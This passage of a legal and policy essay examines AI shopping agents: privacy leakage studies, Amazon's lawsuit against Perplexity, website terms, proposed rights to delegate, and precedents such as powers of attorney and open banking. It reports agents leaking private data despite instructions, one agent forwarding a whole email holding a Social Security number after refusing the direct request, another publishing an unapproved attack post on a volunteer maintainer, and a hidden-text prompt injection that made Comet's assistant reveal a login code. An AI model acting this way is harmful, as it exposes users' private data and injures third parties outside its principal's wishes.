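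Those models are old, but later ones had similar trouble. *CIMemories* (Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2025) gave models the stored memories of invented users, each with more than 100 personal attributes, and tasks for which some attributes were necessary and others inappropriate to share. GPT-5 had wrongly revealed 0.1% of attributes after one task and 9.6% after 40. The figure reached 25.1% when the researchers ran the same prompts five times. A user who judges her agent by one careful email could badly underestimate what it will reveal over a month.

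Telling the models to be more careful didn't solve the problem, because they tended to share either everything or nothing, and a model that shares nothing can't get a coat delivered.

Bargaining is harder still, because sharing some private facts helps to reach a deal. *MAGPIE* (Juneja and colleagues, 2025) set up 200 tasks in which several agents had to cooperate while each kept some information private. Gemini 2.5 Pro leaked up to 50.7% of the sensitive information and GPT-5 up to 35.1%, despite explicit instructions not to. These rates are probably higher than in routine shopping, because the researchers designed the tasks so that the private information mattered to the outcome. Newer models may leak less.

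Simulations can miss what happens when people deliberately pressure an agent. In the 2026 experiment by Shapira and colleagues that led to the disclosure of 124 emails, researchers spent two weeks interacting with agents that had real email accounts. One agent refused a direct request for a Social Security number but then forwarded the whole email that contained it. A rule against revealing a particular fact has to cover every document that contains it.

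### A blog post that nobody approved

In February 2026 an AI agent calling itself MJ Rathbun submitted a code change to Matplotlib, a widely used Python charting library. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected the change because the project wanted human contributors for that task. The agent then researched him and published a blog post that accused him of prejudice and insecurity. Shambaugh described what happened in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*.

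The agent's operator later came forward anonymously and said they had neither told the agent to write the post nor read it before publication. But they had let the agent run a blog with little supervision, under standing instructions that encouraged strong opinions and told it not to back down. The code review and the post are well documented in public, but the operator's account is hard to verify.

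If the account is true, the operator hadn't approved the post but had given the agent permission to publish without asking. A court would probably treat much of the post as opinion, which isn't defamatory. If it had contained a false and damaging fact, Shambaugh could have argued that letting such an agent publish unsupervised was negligent, though he would first have had to find out whom to sue. Requiring approval before each post might have prevented this one, although people who approve many prompts often stop reading them.

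### The coat buyer's address

The coat buyer told her agent to keep her home address private until it had placed an order. Before then, the agent shouldn't put the address in a message to a seller or forward an old receipt that shows it. The law generally doesn't require a consumer to reveal where she lives just to ask about a coat, so her preference can decide whether the agent shares her address.

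The instruction is less clear at checkout, because most shops ask for the address before they accept the order. An agent that took her words literally could not buy from them. She presumably means that it may enter the address once it has chosen the coat and is about to pay, but even that carries some risk. *Leaky Forms* (Senol and colleagues, 2022), a study of 100,000 popular websites, found that trackers collected email addresses before the visitor submitted a form on 1,844 sites when visited from the EU and 2,950 when visited from the United States. A street address could leak the same way if the agent fills in the form and then abandons the purchase.

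The law requires some other disclosures regardless of her instruction. If the agent phones a seller with an AI voice, the FCC's rule generally requires it to identify whoever is responsible for the call and give a phone number, but not a home address. If she wants to stay anonymous, the agent should write instead. In the EU, the provider must also let a human seller know that the agent is software.

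Once the shop has the address, her instruction to the agent no longer controls what happens to it. The shop needs it for delivery and can pass it to a courier. In the EU, the GDPR limits what else the shop may do with it. In the United States, the limits depend mostly on state privacy law and the shop's own promises.

If the agent reveals the address too early, a seller who only received it has probably done nothing wrong. The buyer's best claim would be against the agent provider, especially if the provider had promised to follow her privacy settings. But she might struggle to show a financial loss, and damages wouldn't make the address private again.

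It would be safer to keep the address from the agent until it needs it. OpenAI's wallet already does this with card numbers. A provider could do the same with addresses by having ordinary software fill in the delivery field after the buyer approves the purchase, either directly or through a rule she has set. This wouldn't work if the agent could also find the address in her email.

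## Can a website refuse an agent that the user has authorised?

A website can usually refuse a user's agent. No general American law requires a shop to serve a customer's AI agent, so a shop may block agents with software or ban them in its terms. Courts have had more trouble deciding whether the shop can also sue the agent provider for hacking if the agent keeps accessing the site.

The main US hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 (CFAA), makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer without authorisation. A company that has lost at least $5,000 can usually sue under it too. The Act doesn't specify whose permission counts when a customer has agreed to let an agent log in to their account with an online shop but the shop hasn't.

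### Users agreed, but Facebook didn't

The leading case before AI agents was *Facebook v Power Ventures*. Power Ventures ran Power.com, which let people see their accounts on several social networks in one place. In December 2008 it offered $100 each to the first 100 users who recruited 100 friends, and with users' agreement it sent invitations through their Facebook accounts. Facebook sent a cease-and-desist letter and blocked Power's IP address, the number that identifies a computer on the internet. Power switched to other addresses and carried on.

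The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for nine western states, decided the case in 2016. According to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026), the court held that a platform can withdraw a third party's access even if users have willingly shared their login details, and that continuing to access the site after a cease-and-desist letter is unauthorised. Before the letter, Power could reasonably have thought that the users' consent was enough. The court also held that breaking a website's terms of use isn't hacking unless there is some additional factor, which in this case was the letter.

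The court compared Power to someone who borrows the key to a friend's safe deposit box and arrives at the bank with a shotgun. The bank may throw him out even though the friend gave him permission. In that example, the shotgun gives the bank a good reason to refuse. Most shopping agents are more like a borrower who arrives unarmed and is turned away because the bank prefers to deal with its customers in person. But the court's rule didn't depend on whether the platform had a good reason. Power owed Facebook about $80,000.

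### Amazon sues Perplexity

Perplexity, an AI search company, makes a web browser called Comet with a built-in AI agent called the Assistant. A user can ask the Assistant to find something on Amazon and order it through her own account.

Amazon says it put up a technical barrier against the Assistant in August 2025 and that Perplexity released an update within a day that got around it. On 31 October, Amazon's lawyer wrote in *Demand to Cease and Desist* (Kaba, 2025) that Perplexity had "persistently refused to operate transparently" and told it to stop. Perplexity published a blog post accusing Amazon of bullying (Engadget, *Amazon and Perplexity are fighting over the future of AI shopping*).

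Amazon sued Perplexity on 4 November under the CFAA and its California equivalent. According to PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*, Amazon alleges in its complaint that Comet disguises itself as Google Chrome, which would make it hard to tell the agent from a human customer.

In March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney, in San Francisco, ordered Perplexity to keep the Assistant out of Amazon customers' accounts until the trial. MediaPost's *Judge Bans Perplexity Shopping Agent From Amazon* quotes her finding that Comet enters accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon". Under *Power Ventures*, those facts favoured Amazon. She refused Perplexity's request for a $1 billion bond, which would have compensated the company if the order later proved wrong (see PPC Land's *Perplexity fights back*).

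The Ninth Circuit paused the order before it took effect, according to Bloomberg's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026). On 4 August, it set the order aside because Amazon was unlikely to win its hacking claims. On 18 August, Amazon asked the full court to rehear the case, as FindLaw (2026) reported. The court declined on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

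The case then went back to Judge Chesney. On 21 September, Amazon filed an amended complaint that relies on contract law instead of hacking law, according to *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026). Amazon also accused Perplexity of telling the Ninth Circuit something that its own servers contradicted. Judge Chesney had already set a trial for 27 September 2027, as *Amazon-Perplexity AI dispute over AI shopping agents gets trial date* (Miller, 2026) reported in May. So far the courts have ruled only on what Amazon is likely to prove, and neither side has won.

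### Whose computer asked for the page?

To win under the CFAA, Amazon would have to prove that Perplexity intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation, that it obtained information from it, and that Amazon lost at least $5,000 in a year. The Ninth Circuit addressed only whether Perplexity had "accessed" a computer.

ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026) quotes the court's description of how the Assistant works. The Assistant takes screenshots of the user's browser and sends them from her computer to Perplexity's servers. The servers send back instructions for navigating Amazon, and the browser carries them out.

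The court concluded that the Assistant can't be the one that accesses Amazon under the CFAA, because the statute applies to "whoever" accesses a computer, and "whoever" means a person or an organisation. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) quotes the opinion as saying that the Assistant, however advanced, is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes".

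A company does count as a person, so that point doesn't protect Perplexity. The court sided with Perplexity because, as Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) explains, the user's browser sent the requests and Perplexity's servers never communicated directly with Amazon's. In the court's view, the user was therefore the person who accessed Amazon. In *Power Ventures*, by contrast, the company itself had accessed Facebook.

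The court also relied on the rule of lenity, under which judges read an unclear criminal statute in favour of the accused. If using a shopping agent against a shop's wishes counted as hacking, ordinary customers could be committing a crime, and the court didn't want to interpret the statute that way.

The court's reasoning about California's law is less convincing. That law is broader because it also covers someone who causes access, and it defines access to include instructing a computer or causing input to it. Perplexity's servers determine where the browser clicks next, so Amazon can plausibly argue that they cause input to its computers. The court answered that the law still focuses on the person who accesses the computer or causes the access, and that this person was the user.

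The ruling may weaken the coat buyer's position in her dispute over the $260. If her agent is only a tool she uses to visit the shop herself, it is easier to argue that she also placed the order herself. But the court limited its holding to "access" under the hacking law and to the facts before it. It expressly left open whether Perplexity could be liable for the Assistant's actions in other contexts, including tort claims (civil claims for wrongs other than breach of contract).

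### Agents that run on the provider's computers

The Assistant's requests leave from the user's machine, but ChatGPT's cloud browser runs on remote computers, and OpenAI's dots have their own computers. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) explains why the result could change if the provider's servers connected directly to the shop.

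The table applies the two Ninth Circuit decisions to three designs, assuming that the shop has told the provider to stop.

| Design | Whose computer contacts the shop | Probable position under the CFAA |
|---|---|---|
| An agent in the user's own browser, such as Comet's Assistant | The user's | The user accesses the shop, so the provider is probably safe |
| An agent in a browser on remote servers, such as ChatGPT's cloud browser | One that the provider runs or rents | The provider looks more like Power Ventures |
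| An agent that uses the shop's own checkout interface | The provider's, with the shop's permission | The provider is safe until the shop withdraws permission |

A cloud provider could still argue that its user visits the shop on a computer she borrows from the provider. Eric Goldman, a law professor who added comments to McCarthy's post, compares the case with *Cablevision*, in which a cable company let customers record television programmes on its equipment. The court held that the customers made the copies, because they pressed the button. The comparison is weaker for a shopping agent, though, because the cable customers chose what to record, whereas the coat buyer's agent chose the coat.

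Goldman's other comparison favours Amazon. In *Ticketmaster v RMG* (2007), RMG supplied software that ticket brokers used to buy scarce tickets. As Goldman understands the facts, RMG also relayed the brokers' requests through its own internet addresses so that Ticketmaster would block fewer of them. Ticketmaster won on several legal theories. Goldman expects courts to look closely at what each provider does for its users, and to treat the provider as the relevant actor if it crosses a line that is "undefined and currently invisible". Providers will find it expensive to litigate where that line falls.

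Whether the browser runs on the user's laptop or in a data centre is also an odd basis for a rule. It makes almost no difference to the coat buyer, and Perplexity's servers choose the next click in either case. The ruling gives providers a reason to run agents on users' own devices, where an agent may be able to reach every account the user is logged in to, and stops working when she closes the laptop.

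The Ninth Circuit ruled on the record it had, and the technical facts may change as the case goes on. Proof that Perplexity's servers contact Amazon directly would reopen the hacking claim. Amazon could have a stronger case against Muse. Amazon says Muse appears to capture and store customers' credentials, while Meta says the credentials go into secure storage that lets the agent use them without seeing them. If Meta's own computers then log in to Amazon, Muse resembles Power.com more than Comet.

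Even then, Amazon would need to prove its loss. In 2024 a Delaware jury found that Booking.com had broken the CFAA by inducing another company to access part of Ryanair's website without permission. The judge threw out the verdict in January 2025 because Ryanair hadn't shown the required $5,000 in losses. A company can also be accused of hacking through someone else's access, as Booking.com was, and other courts may take that accusation more seriously than the Ninth Circuit did.

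### What a shop can do without the hacking law

Amazon doesn't need a court's permission to block an agent. On Sunday 20 September it began blocking Muse, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the product. According to Constantin, Muse's users saw a popup saying that access by an unauthorised AI agent breaches the Conditions of Use, "to which our customers have agreed". TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) reports that Amazon also plans to block Google's and OpenAI's agents.

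Blocking works only if the shop can recognise the agent. Amazon complains that Muse doesn't identify itself while browsing, but agents have little reason to identify themselves to a shop that will turn them away. Shops can look for inhumanly regular clicks or demand extra proof that the visitor is human. Some of those checks will also catch people who use screen readers or click in an unusual way.

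As the popup's last words suggest, Amazon's other option is to restrict agents through its contract with its customers. The Ninth Circuit noted in a footnote that its decision "does not impair Amazon's ability to regulate access" through its terms of service for users. Customers could therefore be breaking that contract when they ask an agent to shop for them.

Whether a website's terms bar an agent that the user has authorised depends on their wording. Engadget quotes two parts of Amazon's conditions as they stood in November 2025. One prohibits "any use of data mining, robots, or similar data gathering and extraction tools". An agent that compares 200 coats is gathering data. If it orders one coat, it is mainly shopping, and a court could decide from the surrounding words that "robots" covers only data-gathering tools. The other part prohibits using account information "for the benefit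 of any third party". The coat buyer would say that her agent uses her account for her own benefit. Amazon would say that the agent provider benefits too, perhaps from the data or a commission.

Other companies have written clearer rules. Since February 2026, eBay's terms have banned automated access without its permission, expressly including "buy-for-me" agents and any system that "attempts to place orders without human review". In July 2025 Shopify, which supplies software to online shops, added a notice for automated visitors to its merchants' sites that prohibited buying agents from completing a payment without a final review step. Under a rule like Shopify's, the coat buyer could use an agent that shows her the order before paying but not one that spends up to $200 by itself. The shop therefore limits her choice of autonomy setting, although it doesn't object to agents in general.

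American courts generally enforce online terms if the customer had reasonable notice of them and clearly agreed. Someone who has opened an account usually meets both conditions, even if she didn't read the terms. The shop could then cancel her order or close her account. It could in theory sue her, but suing customers is bad for business, and its damages for one coat would be close to nothing.

The ban also wouldn't release her from the $260 purchase. If the shop accepts an order from an agent that its terms exclude, she generally can't rely on her own breach to escape the contract.

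Amazon would gain more from a claim against the provider, Perplexity. In California, a company can be liable for inducing breach of contract if it knows about a valid contract and intentionally gets someone to break it, and the breach causes damage. After the letter of October 2025, Perplexity could hardly deny knowing Amazon's position. Amazon would still have to show that its terms prohibit the Assistant and that customers' use of it caused Amazon a loss. The claim wouldn't depend on whose computer sent the request, because Perplexity could induce a breach without accessing Amazon's servers itself.

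A claim that agents trespass on Amazon's computers looks weaker. In 2003 the California Supreme Court rejected Intel's claim against a former employee who had sent mass emails to as many as 35,000 of its staff, because the emails hadn't damaged or impaired its computers. A federal decision from 2000 would help Amazon more. It stopped a price-comparison site from searching eBay about 100,000 times a day, partly because the judge worried about what would happen if other companies did the same. Amazon could make a similar argument if agent orders are growing as fast as Forter reports, though its servers can presumably handle heavy traffic.

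### Should the shop or the customer decide?

Several civil liberties and technology groups filed briefs supporting Perplexity as amici curiae, outsiders who advise a court. EFF's *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026), joined by Mozilla and others, argued that Perplexity itself doesn't access Amazon, and EFF later welcomed the ruling as technically correct because users operate the tool. People have long chosen the software they use to visit websites. A password manager fills in the login page, and an ad blocker hides ads the website's owner wants them to see. If the owner could bring a hacking claim over a tool it disliked, it would gain a lot of control over what people run on their own computers.

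The American Civil Liberties Union and Columbia University's Knight Institute were worried about journalists and researchers. Knight Institute's *Amazon v. Perplexity AI* (2026) explains that many of them study platforms with tools that rely on volunteers' accounts, much as Perplexity's agent relies on its users' accounts. In 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers whose browser extension collected political advertisements from volunteers' feeds. Under a broad reading of *Power Ventures*, Facebook could have accused the researchers of hacking if they had continued.

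Perplexity's argument is mostly about competition. In its blog post it accused Amazon of caring more about showing advertisements than about making shopping easier. Amazon earned more than $56 billion from advertising in 2024, and an agent told to find the cheapest suitable coat may ignore the sponsored ones. A customer who compares shops through an agent can also leave Amazon more easily. Given its market share and its own shopping assistants, Amazon has an obvious motive to keep other companies' agents out.

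Amazon has some good arguments for refusing outside agents. An outside agent in a customer's account can see her orders and spend her money, and Amazon may have to deal with the complaint if something goes wrong. In August 2025, researchers at Brave, which makes a competing browser, showed that hidden text in a Reddit comment could make Comet's assistant read a one-time login code from the user's email and reveal it. A shop can't inspect such an agent and has no contract that would make the agent's provider pay for any losses.

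According to Constantin, Amazon also objects that agents bypass the personalised parts of its pages and show people products without regard to their shopping history. This seems more a reason for customers to avoid a bad agent than a reason to forbid them to use it, and some customers will consider the lack of personalisation an advantage.

The most general argument for letting a website refuse is that the business should have to consent. In a statement that Constantin quotes, Amazon says that outside shopping services should work openly and let each business decide "whether or not to participate". It compares them with food delivery apps and restaurants. California law gives the comparison some support, because since 2021 it has prohibited delivery platforms from offering a restaurant's food without its agreement. But California needed a statute to do that, and the statute regulates companies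 that advertise a restaurant to the public, not a diner who sends a friend to collect her dinner.

Amazon hasn't always followed its own principle. Its "Buy for Me" feature uses an AI agent to order from other retailers' websites. In January 2026 several small retailers complained that Amazon had listed their products without asking them, and Amazon replied that they could opt out.

The security argument supports requiring agents to identify themselves and not to handle passwords, but it doesn't obviously support a complete ban on agents that meet both requirements. A shop can use identification to exclude every agent, however safe, so providers who fear exclusion will keep their agents disguised. Goldman sees the same conflict in websites' terms of service. If every website's ban had legal force, people who didn't check each site's rules could break the law unknowingly. But Amazon clearly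 told Perplexity to stay away, and server owners need some legally backed way to tell hostile visitors the same.

### A federal right to delegate

Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act (S. 5051), introduced in July 2026, would give users of the largest platforms a right to delegate to an AI agent, so those platforms could no longer decide whether to refuse one. The rule would apply to platforms with at least 50 million users. Amazon is far above that threshold, but a small coat shop could go on refusing agents.

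The right comes with conditions for agent providers. They would have to register with the Federal Trade Commission, the main federal consumer protection agency, and would owe users duties that users couldn't waive. The bill also provides for standard terms of delegation and lets users revoke what they have delegated.

Warner tried something similar with the ACCESS Act, which he first introduced in 2019 with Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal. It would have let people appoint an outside company to manage their accounts on communications platforms with more than 100 million monthly users in the United States. Those companies would have had to register with the Federal Trade Commission, and couldn't have used their access to benefit themselves at the user's expense. Congress never passed it. AI agents make the idea more useful, because many people now have software that could shop for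 them, while few in 2019 were looking for a company to manage their Facebook settings.

Registration partly addresses Amazon's complaint about disguised agents. Platforms have less reason to fear agents that are registered, and if platforms must admit those agents, providers have less reason to disguise them. But registration may suit Meta and OpenAI better than someone who runs an open-source agent on her own computer. If she had to register as a provider to benefit from the right, she would probably give up and use a large company's agent.

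Under ordinary agency law, a principal can consent to a conflict of interest. The duties that users can't waive would change that. They would protect the coat buyer from an agent that picks the more expensive coat to earn a commission, if they cover that. They could also stop her from using an agent that she knows is funded by commissions but wants because it is free.

Standard terms could make limits much easier for platforms to read. If every agent expressed a spending cap in the same way, Amazon could no longer say that it couldn't understand the coat buyer's $200 limit. An instruction such as "don't tell sellers how much I'm willing to pay" would be harder to standardise.

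The bill's largest omission is that it doesn't determine when an agent binds its user or who bears the loss if the agent goes wrong. Suppose the coat buyer's registered agent uses her new right to shop on Amazon and spends $260, which is $60 over her limit. She may have good records of that limit, since the bill would generally require agents to keep them. But a court would still have to use agency law, electronic contracting statutes and card rules to decide whether she owes the money. The provider's duties to her might support a claim for the extra $60, but they don't affect what she owes the shop.

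That gap would matter more if the bill passed. At the moment, a shop that worries about unauthorised orders can refuse agents. A platform that had to accept them would want to know in advance whether it could keep the money from such orders, and would probably write terms that favoured itself. The bill would therefore give users' agents access to the largest shops but let those shops write the rules on mistakes, subject to any limits the courts impose.

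Both houses also have only a few weeks to pass the bill before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027. If they don't, it will lapse and someone will have to introduce it again.

### A European right to use an assistant

The European Law Institute's model rules on digital assistants, from April 2025, also propose a right for consumers to use such assistants. Unlike Warner's bill, the rules cover when an assistant binds its user and what its supplier is liable for, probably because the institute started from consumer contract law, while the bill continues an earlier attempt to open up large platforms. A shop that has to accept agents under such rules at least has some idea of what it will owe if an agent overspends.

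The model rules have no legal force unless a legislature adopts them, and existing European law leaves shops a good deal of freedom to refuse. In 2015 the EU's Court of Justice held that database law didn't prevent Ryanair from using its website's terms to restrict how a price-comparison site took its flight data. A shop could try the same against a consumer's agent, but its terms would then have to be fair to consumers under EU law.

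EU law already gives users one partial right to delegate. The Digital Markets Act imposes special duties on "gatekeepers", very large platforms that generally have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, and Amazon's marketplace is one of them. A gatekeeper must give users, and any third party they authorise, free and continuous access to the data those users have provided or generated. A European coat buyer can therefore let a service read her Amazon order history to learn her size and what she usually spends. The rule covers only data, so it doesn't oblige Amazon to let that service place an order.

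A right to use an assistant would fill that gap only if shops couldn't get around it. A shop required to accept agents could still put a puzzle on its checkout page that software can't solve, and say it is for security. Some security exceptions are unavoidable, since no shop should have to admit an agent that an attacker has taken over. European banks already face this problem, because they must let licensed payment services into a customer's account if the customer agrees. Shopping agents have no licence that a shop could check. A legislator would have to either create one, as Warner's registration requirement begins to do, or let each shop judge which agents are safe.

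## When has a personal setting been given legal force before?

Some businesses already have to act on a choice that a customer made without their involvement. In many American states, a bank has to accept a customer's power of attorney. Websites in California have to obey a privacy signal from a visitor's browser, and European banks have to give an outside company access to a customer's account if the customer consents. In each case, lawmakers or regulators set a standard form for the choice and specified what businesses must do in response. The coat buyer's $200 limit does not yet have a standard form with that kind of legal effect.

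### A document that a bank can't simply refuse

A power of attorney is a document in which one person authorises another to act for her, often so that a relative can pay her bills if she becomes ill. Home-made ones vary a lot, so a bank clerk has to work out what each one allows. NCCUSL's *Uniform Power of Attorney Act* (2006), a model law from the commissioners who also drafted UETA, offers a standard form. By October 2023, 30 states had a similar process, according to the Michigan Legislature's *House Bills 4644 through 4646* (2023), an analysis of the bills that then added Michigan to the group.

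The form lists 13 subjects, such as "Taxes" and "Banks and Other Financial Institutions", and the principal initials the ones she wants to hand over. Initialing a subject has the same effect as copying out a whole section of the statute. Suppose the coat buyer appoints a human assistant and initials "Tangible Personal Property". The assistant may now buy her a coat, but may also sell the coats she already owns or pledge them as security for a loan. The statute defines each kind of power but leaves amounts to her, so she would have to write her $200 limit in her own words on the few blank lines under "Special Instructions".

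A general grant doesn't include the most dangerous powers, even if she initials all 13 subjects. The assistant can make gifts, change a beneficiary, revoke a trust or pass authority to someone else only if she expressly allows it. On the form, she initials each of these powers separately, below a warning that they could "significantly reduce your property". The rule on passing authority to others would be worth copying for AI agents, since one that appoints helpers can multiply a spending limit.

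Strangers accept the form mainly because the Act protects them when they do. If a notary appears to have verified the principal's signature, anyone who accepts the document in good faith may assume that it is valid and that the agent is acting within the authority it grants. Only actual knowledge of a problem removes this protection, and the Act defines good faith as "honesty in fact". Apparent authority, by contrast, protects a third party only if its belief is reasonable. Under the Act, a shop assistant who honestly didn't read the special instructions would be protected when selling the $260 coat, and the buyer would have to recover her money from the person she appointed.

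The standard form gives the principal's private choice legal force, but it also puts that risk on her. The commissioners did this deliberately, because people are reluctant to accept a document that might cost them money.

If a business refuses the document without good cause, a court can order it to accept the document and pay the legal costs of the dispute. The business has seven business days to accept the document or ask for a sworn statement, a translation or a lawyer's opinion. If it asks, it has five more business days to accept after receiving what it asked for. It may not insist on a different form. States can choose a narrower version that penalises only refusals of the statutory form.

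The exceptions are broad, though. A business may refuse if it believes in good faith that the agent lacks authority, or if it wouldn't have had to deal with the principal herself. Since a clothes shop can generally choose its customers, the Act probably wouldn't make it serve the coat buyer's assistant, let alone her software.

### Refusals and abuse

The penalty was a response to a common complaint that powers of attorney were hard to get accepted. In a national survey that the commissioners cite, 63% of respondents, mostly lawyers, reported occasional difficulty, and another 17% reported frequent difficulty. Whitton (2007), the law professor who served as the Act's Reporter, concludes that a power of attorney is only as effective as other people's willingness to accept it.

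Financial companies still refuse some valid powers of attorney. FindLaw reports that the investment company Vanguard rejected one that Kristen McDermott held for her mother, who had dementia, because it wanted its own form. USAA, a financial company for military members, turned McDermott away because only her mother was a member. AARP's *Why Did Financial Institutions Refuse to Honor Her Power of Attorney?* reports that she had filled out the paperwork carefully. In a state with the refusal penalty, a family in her position could go to court, but that is slow when bills are due within the week.

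When a power of attorney is easily accepted, it is also easier to abuse. The National Center for State Courts (2013) attributes the popularity of powers of attorney to their low cost, ease of signing, privacy and broad scope, all of which also make them useful to a dishonest relative. According to *Financial Powers of Attorney*, about a third of elder financial abuse comes from family and friends, and fraud by the holder of a power of attorney is hard to prevent. Under the Act, the holder normally has to keep records and produce them within 30 days if the principal asks. The holder also has to restore whatever the principal lost through a violation, but this helps only if the holder still has the money.

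### Why sites could ignore Do Not Track

Do Not Track was a browser setting that added a short line to every web page request to signal that the user didn't want to be tracked. Researchers proposed it in 2009, and the main browsers soon offered it. But advertisers and privacy groups never agreed on what "tracking" included, such as whether it covered a site counting its own visitors or limiting how often someone saw the same advertisement. A World Wide Web Consortium working group began developing a standard in 2011 and closed in January 2019 without finishing it.

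No American law required sites to obey the Do Not Track signal. A 2013 California statute required them to disclose how they responded to it, so a site could comply by saying that it ignored the signal.

People also disagreed about whose choice the signal expressed. In 2012 Microsoft announced that the next version of Internet Explorer would send it by default. Advertisers objected that a default setting didn't show what the user wanted. The argument served their interests, but it had some merit, and a shop could make the same objection to a spending limit that an agent provider had set for all its users.

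### What California changed

Global Privacy Control, which a group of researchers, publishers and browser makers launched in 2020, works almost the same way technically. The main difference is the law behind it. The California Consumer Privacy Act lets people tell a business not to sell their personal information or share it for certain targeted advertising, and it defines both "sell" and "share". State regulations require businesses to treat the browser signal as a valid opt-out request. The engineers didn't have to define "tracking", because the legislature had already decided what users could refuse.

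California's attorney general showed in August 2022 that ignoring the Global Privacy Control signal could have legal consequences. Sephora, a cosmetics retailer, had let outside companies install tracking software on its website in exchange for advertising and analytics services. The attorney general treated this as a sale of customers' data and alleged that Sephora hadn't disclosed the sales, had ignored the signal, and hadn't fixed these problems within the 30 days the law then allowed. Sephora settled for $1.2 million without admitting liability and agreed to honour the signal.

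The customers whose signals Sephora had ignored didn't share in that money. The California Act lets individuals sue mostly over data breaches, so enforcing opt-outs is left to the state. Enforcement hasn't ended the problem. In September 2025 the state's privacy agency fined Tractor Supply, a chain of farm and garden shops, $1.35 million, partly for failing to honour such signals.

BCLP's *How the California Opt Me Out Act Will Impact the AdTech Ecosystem* (2025) explains that websites had to recognise the opt-out signal, but browser makers had no duty to offer it. Only a handful of browsers and extensions did so, according to MS Law Group's *From GPC to AB 566*. People who used none of them had to opt out site by site.

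In October 2025, Governor Gavin Newsom signed a California law requiring every browser, on a computer or a phone, to include a setting that sends an opt-out signal by 1 January 2027, according to the California Privacy Protection Agency's *California's Opt Me Out Act* (2026). Orrick's *California enacts browser opt-out signal legislation* (2025) adds that the setting must be easy for a reasonable person to find and configure. A browser maker that complies isn't liable if a website ignores the signal, as Foley & Lardner note.

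The new duty will probably apply to some AI products. The law covers software that consumers use to find and navigate websites, and Perplexity's Comet browser seems to fit even when its assistant does the clicking. It is less clear whether the law covers a remote browser that only an agent operates.

### Letting an outside company into a bank account

Open banking lets a customer give an outside company access to her bank account. In the European Union, the rules come mainly from PSD2, the directive that also requires strong customer authentication. If a customer wants a budgeting app to read her transactions, the app's company must be registered with a financial regulator and obtain her explicit consent. It may look only at the accounts she has chosen and use the data only for the service she asked for. The bank verifies the company's identity and has the customer authenticate herself. It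 can't refuse access merely because it has no contract with the company.

Customers also have to renew the permission. In the EU, they generally have to reauthenticate with their bank every 180 days, up from 90 before July 2023. Britain, which kept similar rules after leaving the EU, has since 2022 required the app to confirm the customer's consent every 90 days. A short expiry protects people who have forgotten about a permission, but it annoys others, and regulators relaxed the earlier rules partly because customers who missed a renewal lost services they still wanted.

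Some outside companies can start payments as well as read data. If one of them sends a payment that the customer didn't authorise, her bank normally refunds her first, then recovers the money from the company if the company was responsible. The company must carry insurance or a similar guarantee against such claims. An American agent provider that only passes the coat buyer's card details to a shop has no equivalent duty.

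Nine British banks had to open their systems first, and several missed the January 2018 deadline. Outside companies in the EU complained for years about unreliable bank interfaces and unnecessary steps that made customers give up.

Britain has since developed variable recurring payments, which are much closer to the coat buyer's limit. A customer lets a company take changing amounts from her account, up to a maximum for each payment and another for each period. Her bank stores both limits and refuses any payment that exceeds either. In 2021 the competition regulator ordered the nine banks to support these payments for moving money between a customer's own accounts. This use is far safer than shopping because the customer keeps the money, but the bank would check a £200 limit in the same way whoever received the payment.

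### The American data rule

The United States has a statute on access to bank data but no working rule. Section 1033 of the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 gives consumers a right to their financial information in electronic form. Saul Ewing's *Open Call* notes that the statute's definition of "consumer" includes an agent, trustee or representative acting for an individual.

The CFPB finalised a rule in October 2024 that covered banks with at least $850 million in assets and some non-banks, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Access to Consumer Financial Data*. These institutions would have had to give companies authorised by the customer 24 months of transactions, account terms and other details. The rule limited those companies to what the requested service reasonably needed, and each authorisation would have ended after a year unless the customer renewed it.

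The largest institutions were due to comply with the CFPB's open banking rule in April 2026. But banks sued, and the CFPB's new leadership refused to defend the rule, according to American Banker's *Court halts compliance with CFPB's final open banking rule*. A federal court in Kentucky stayed the compliance dates on 29 October 2025 (CFPB, *Personal financial data rights*). In April 2026, Cozen O'Connor's *Section 1033 Compliance Date* described the rule as existing "on paper, but not in practice".

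By 6 August 2026 the CFPB had sent a new proposal for White House review but had not published its text, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB Sends New Section 1033 Open Banking Proposal to OIRA for Review* (2026). After that review, a proposal must still go through public comment before it can become a final rule.

One issue in the bureau's August 2025 notice that matters for AI agents is whether a consumer's "representative" must owe her a duty of loyalty. The 2024 rule let a wide range of companies access a consumer's data with her permission, as DLA Piper's *CFPB rulemaking on personal financial data rights* (2025) explains. Morrison Foerster's *On Reconsideration* predicts that the definition will matter a good deal for payments by agents, and reports that bank groups want a narrow one. Under a narrow definition, an agent provider would have to accept the duty before it could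 use the right to read its user's account, which is more than most providers now promise. That would also shut out useful services that won't accept the duty, and it would suit banks that would rather not share data with competitors.

The other issue is fees, which the 2024 rule banned but JPMorganChase and other banks have begun to charge for access. PYMNTS's *CFPB Open Banking Rewrite Could Put Data-Access Fees at Center* cites a law firm's report that the bureau was considering a fixed number of free requests, after which banks could charge. An agent that checks its user's balance before every purchase would use up the free requests much sooner than a budgeting app, which might manage with one a day, so the agent's provider would have a reason to have the agent check less often.

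### The precedents compared

Do Not Track isn't in the table because nobody had to obey it.

| | Power of attorney under the uniform Act | Global Privacy Control in California | Open banking in the EU and Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who defined the terms? | The commissioners, and the legislatures that adopted their text | The legislature and state regulators, while a private group designed the signal | Legislators and financial regulators |
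| Who must obey? | Businesses that receive the document, with wide exceptions | Businesses under the state privacy act, and browser makers from January 2027 | Banks and other companies that hold payment accounts |
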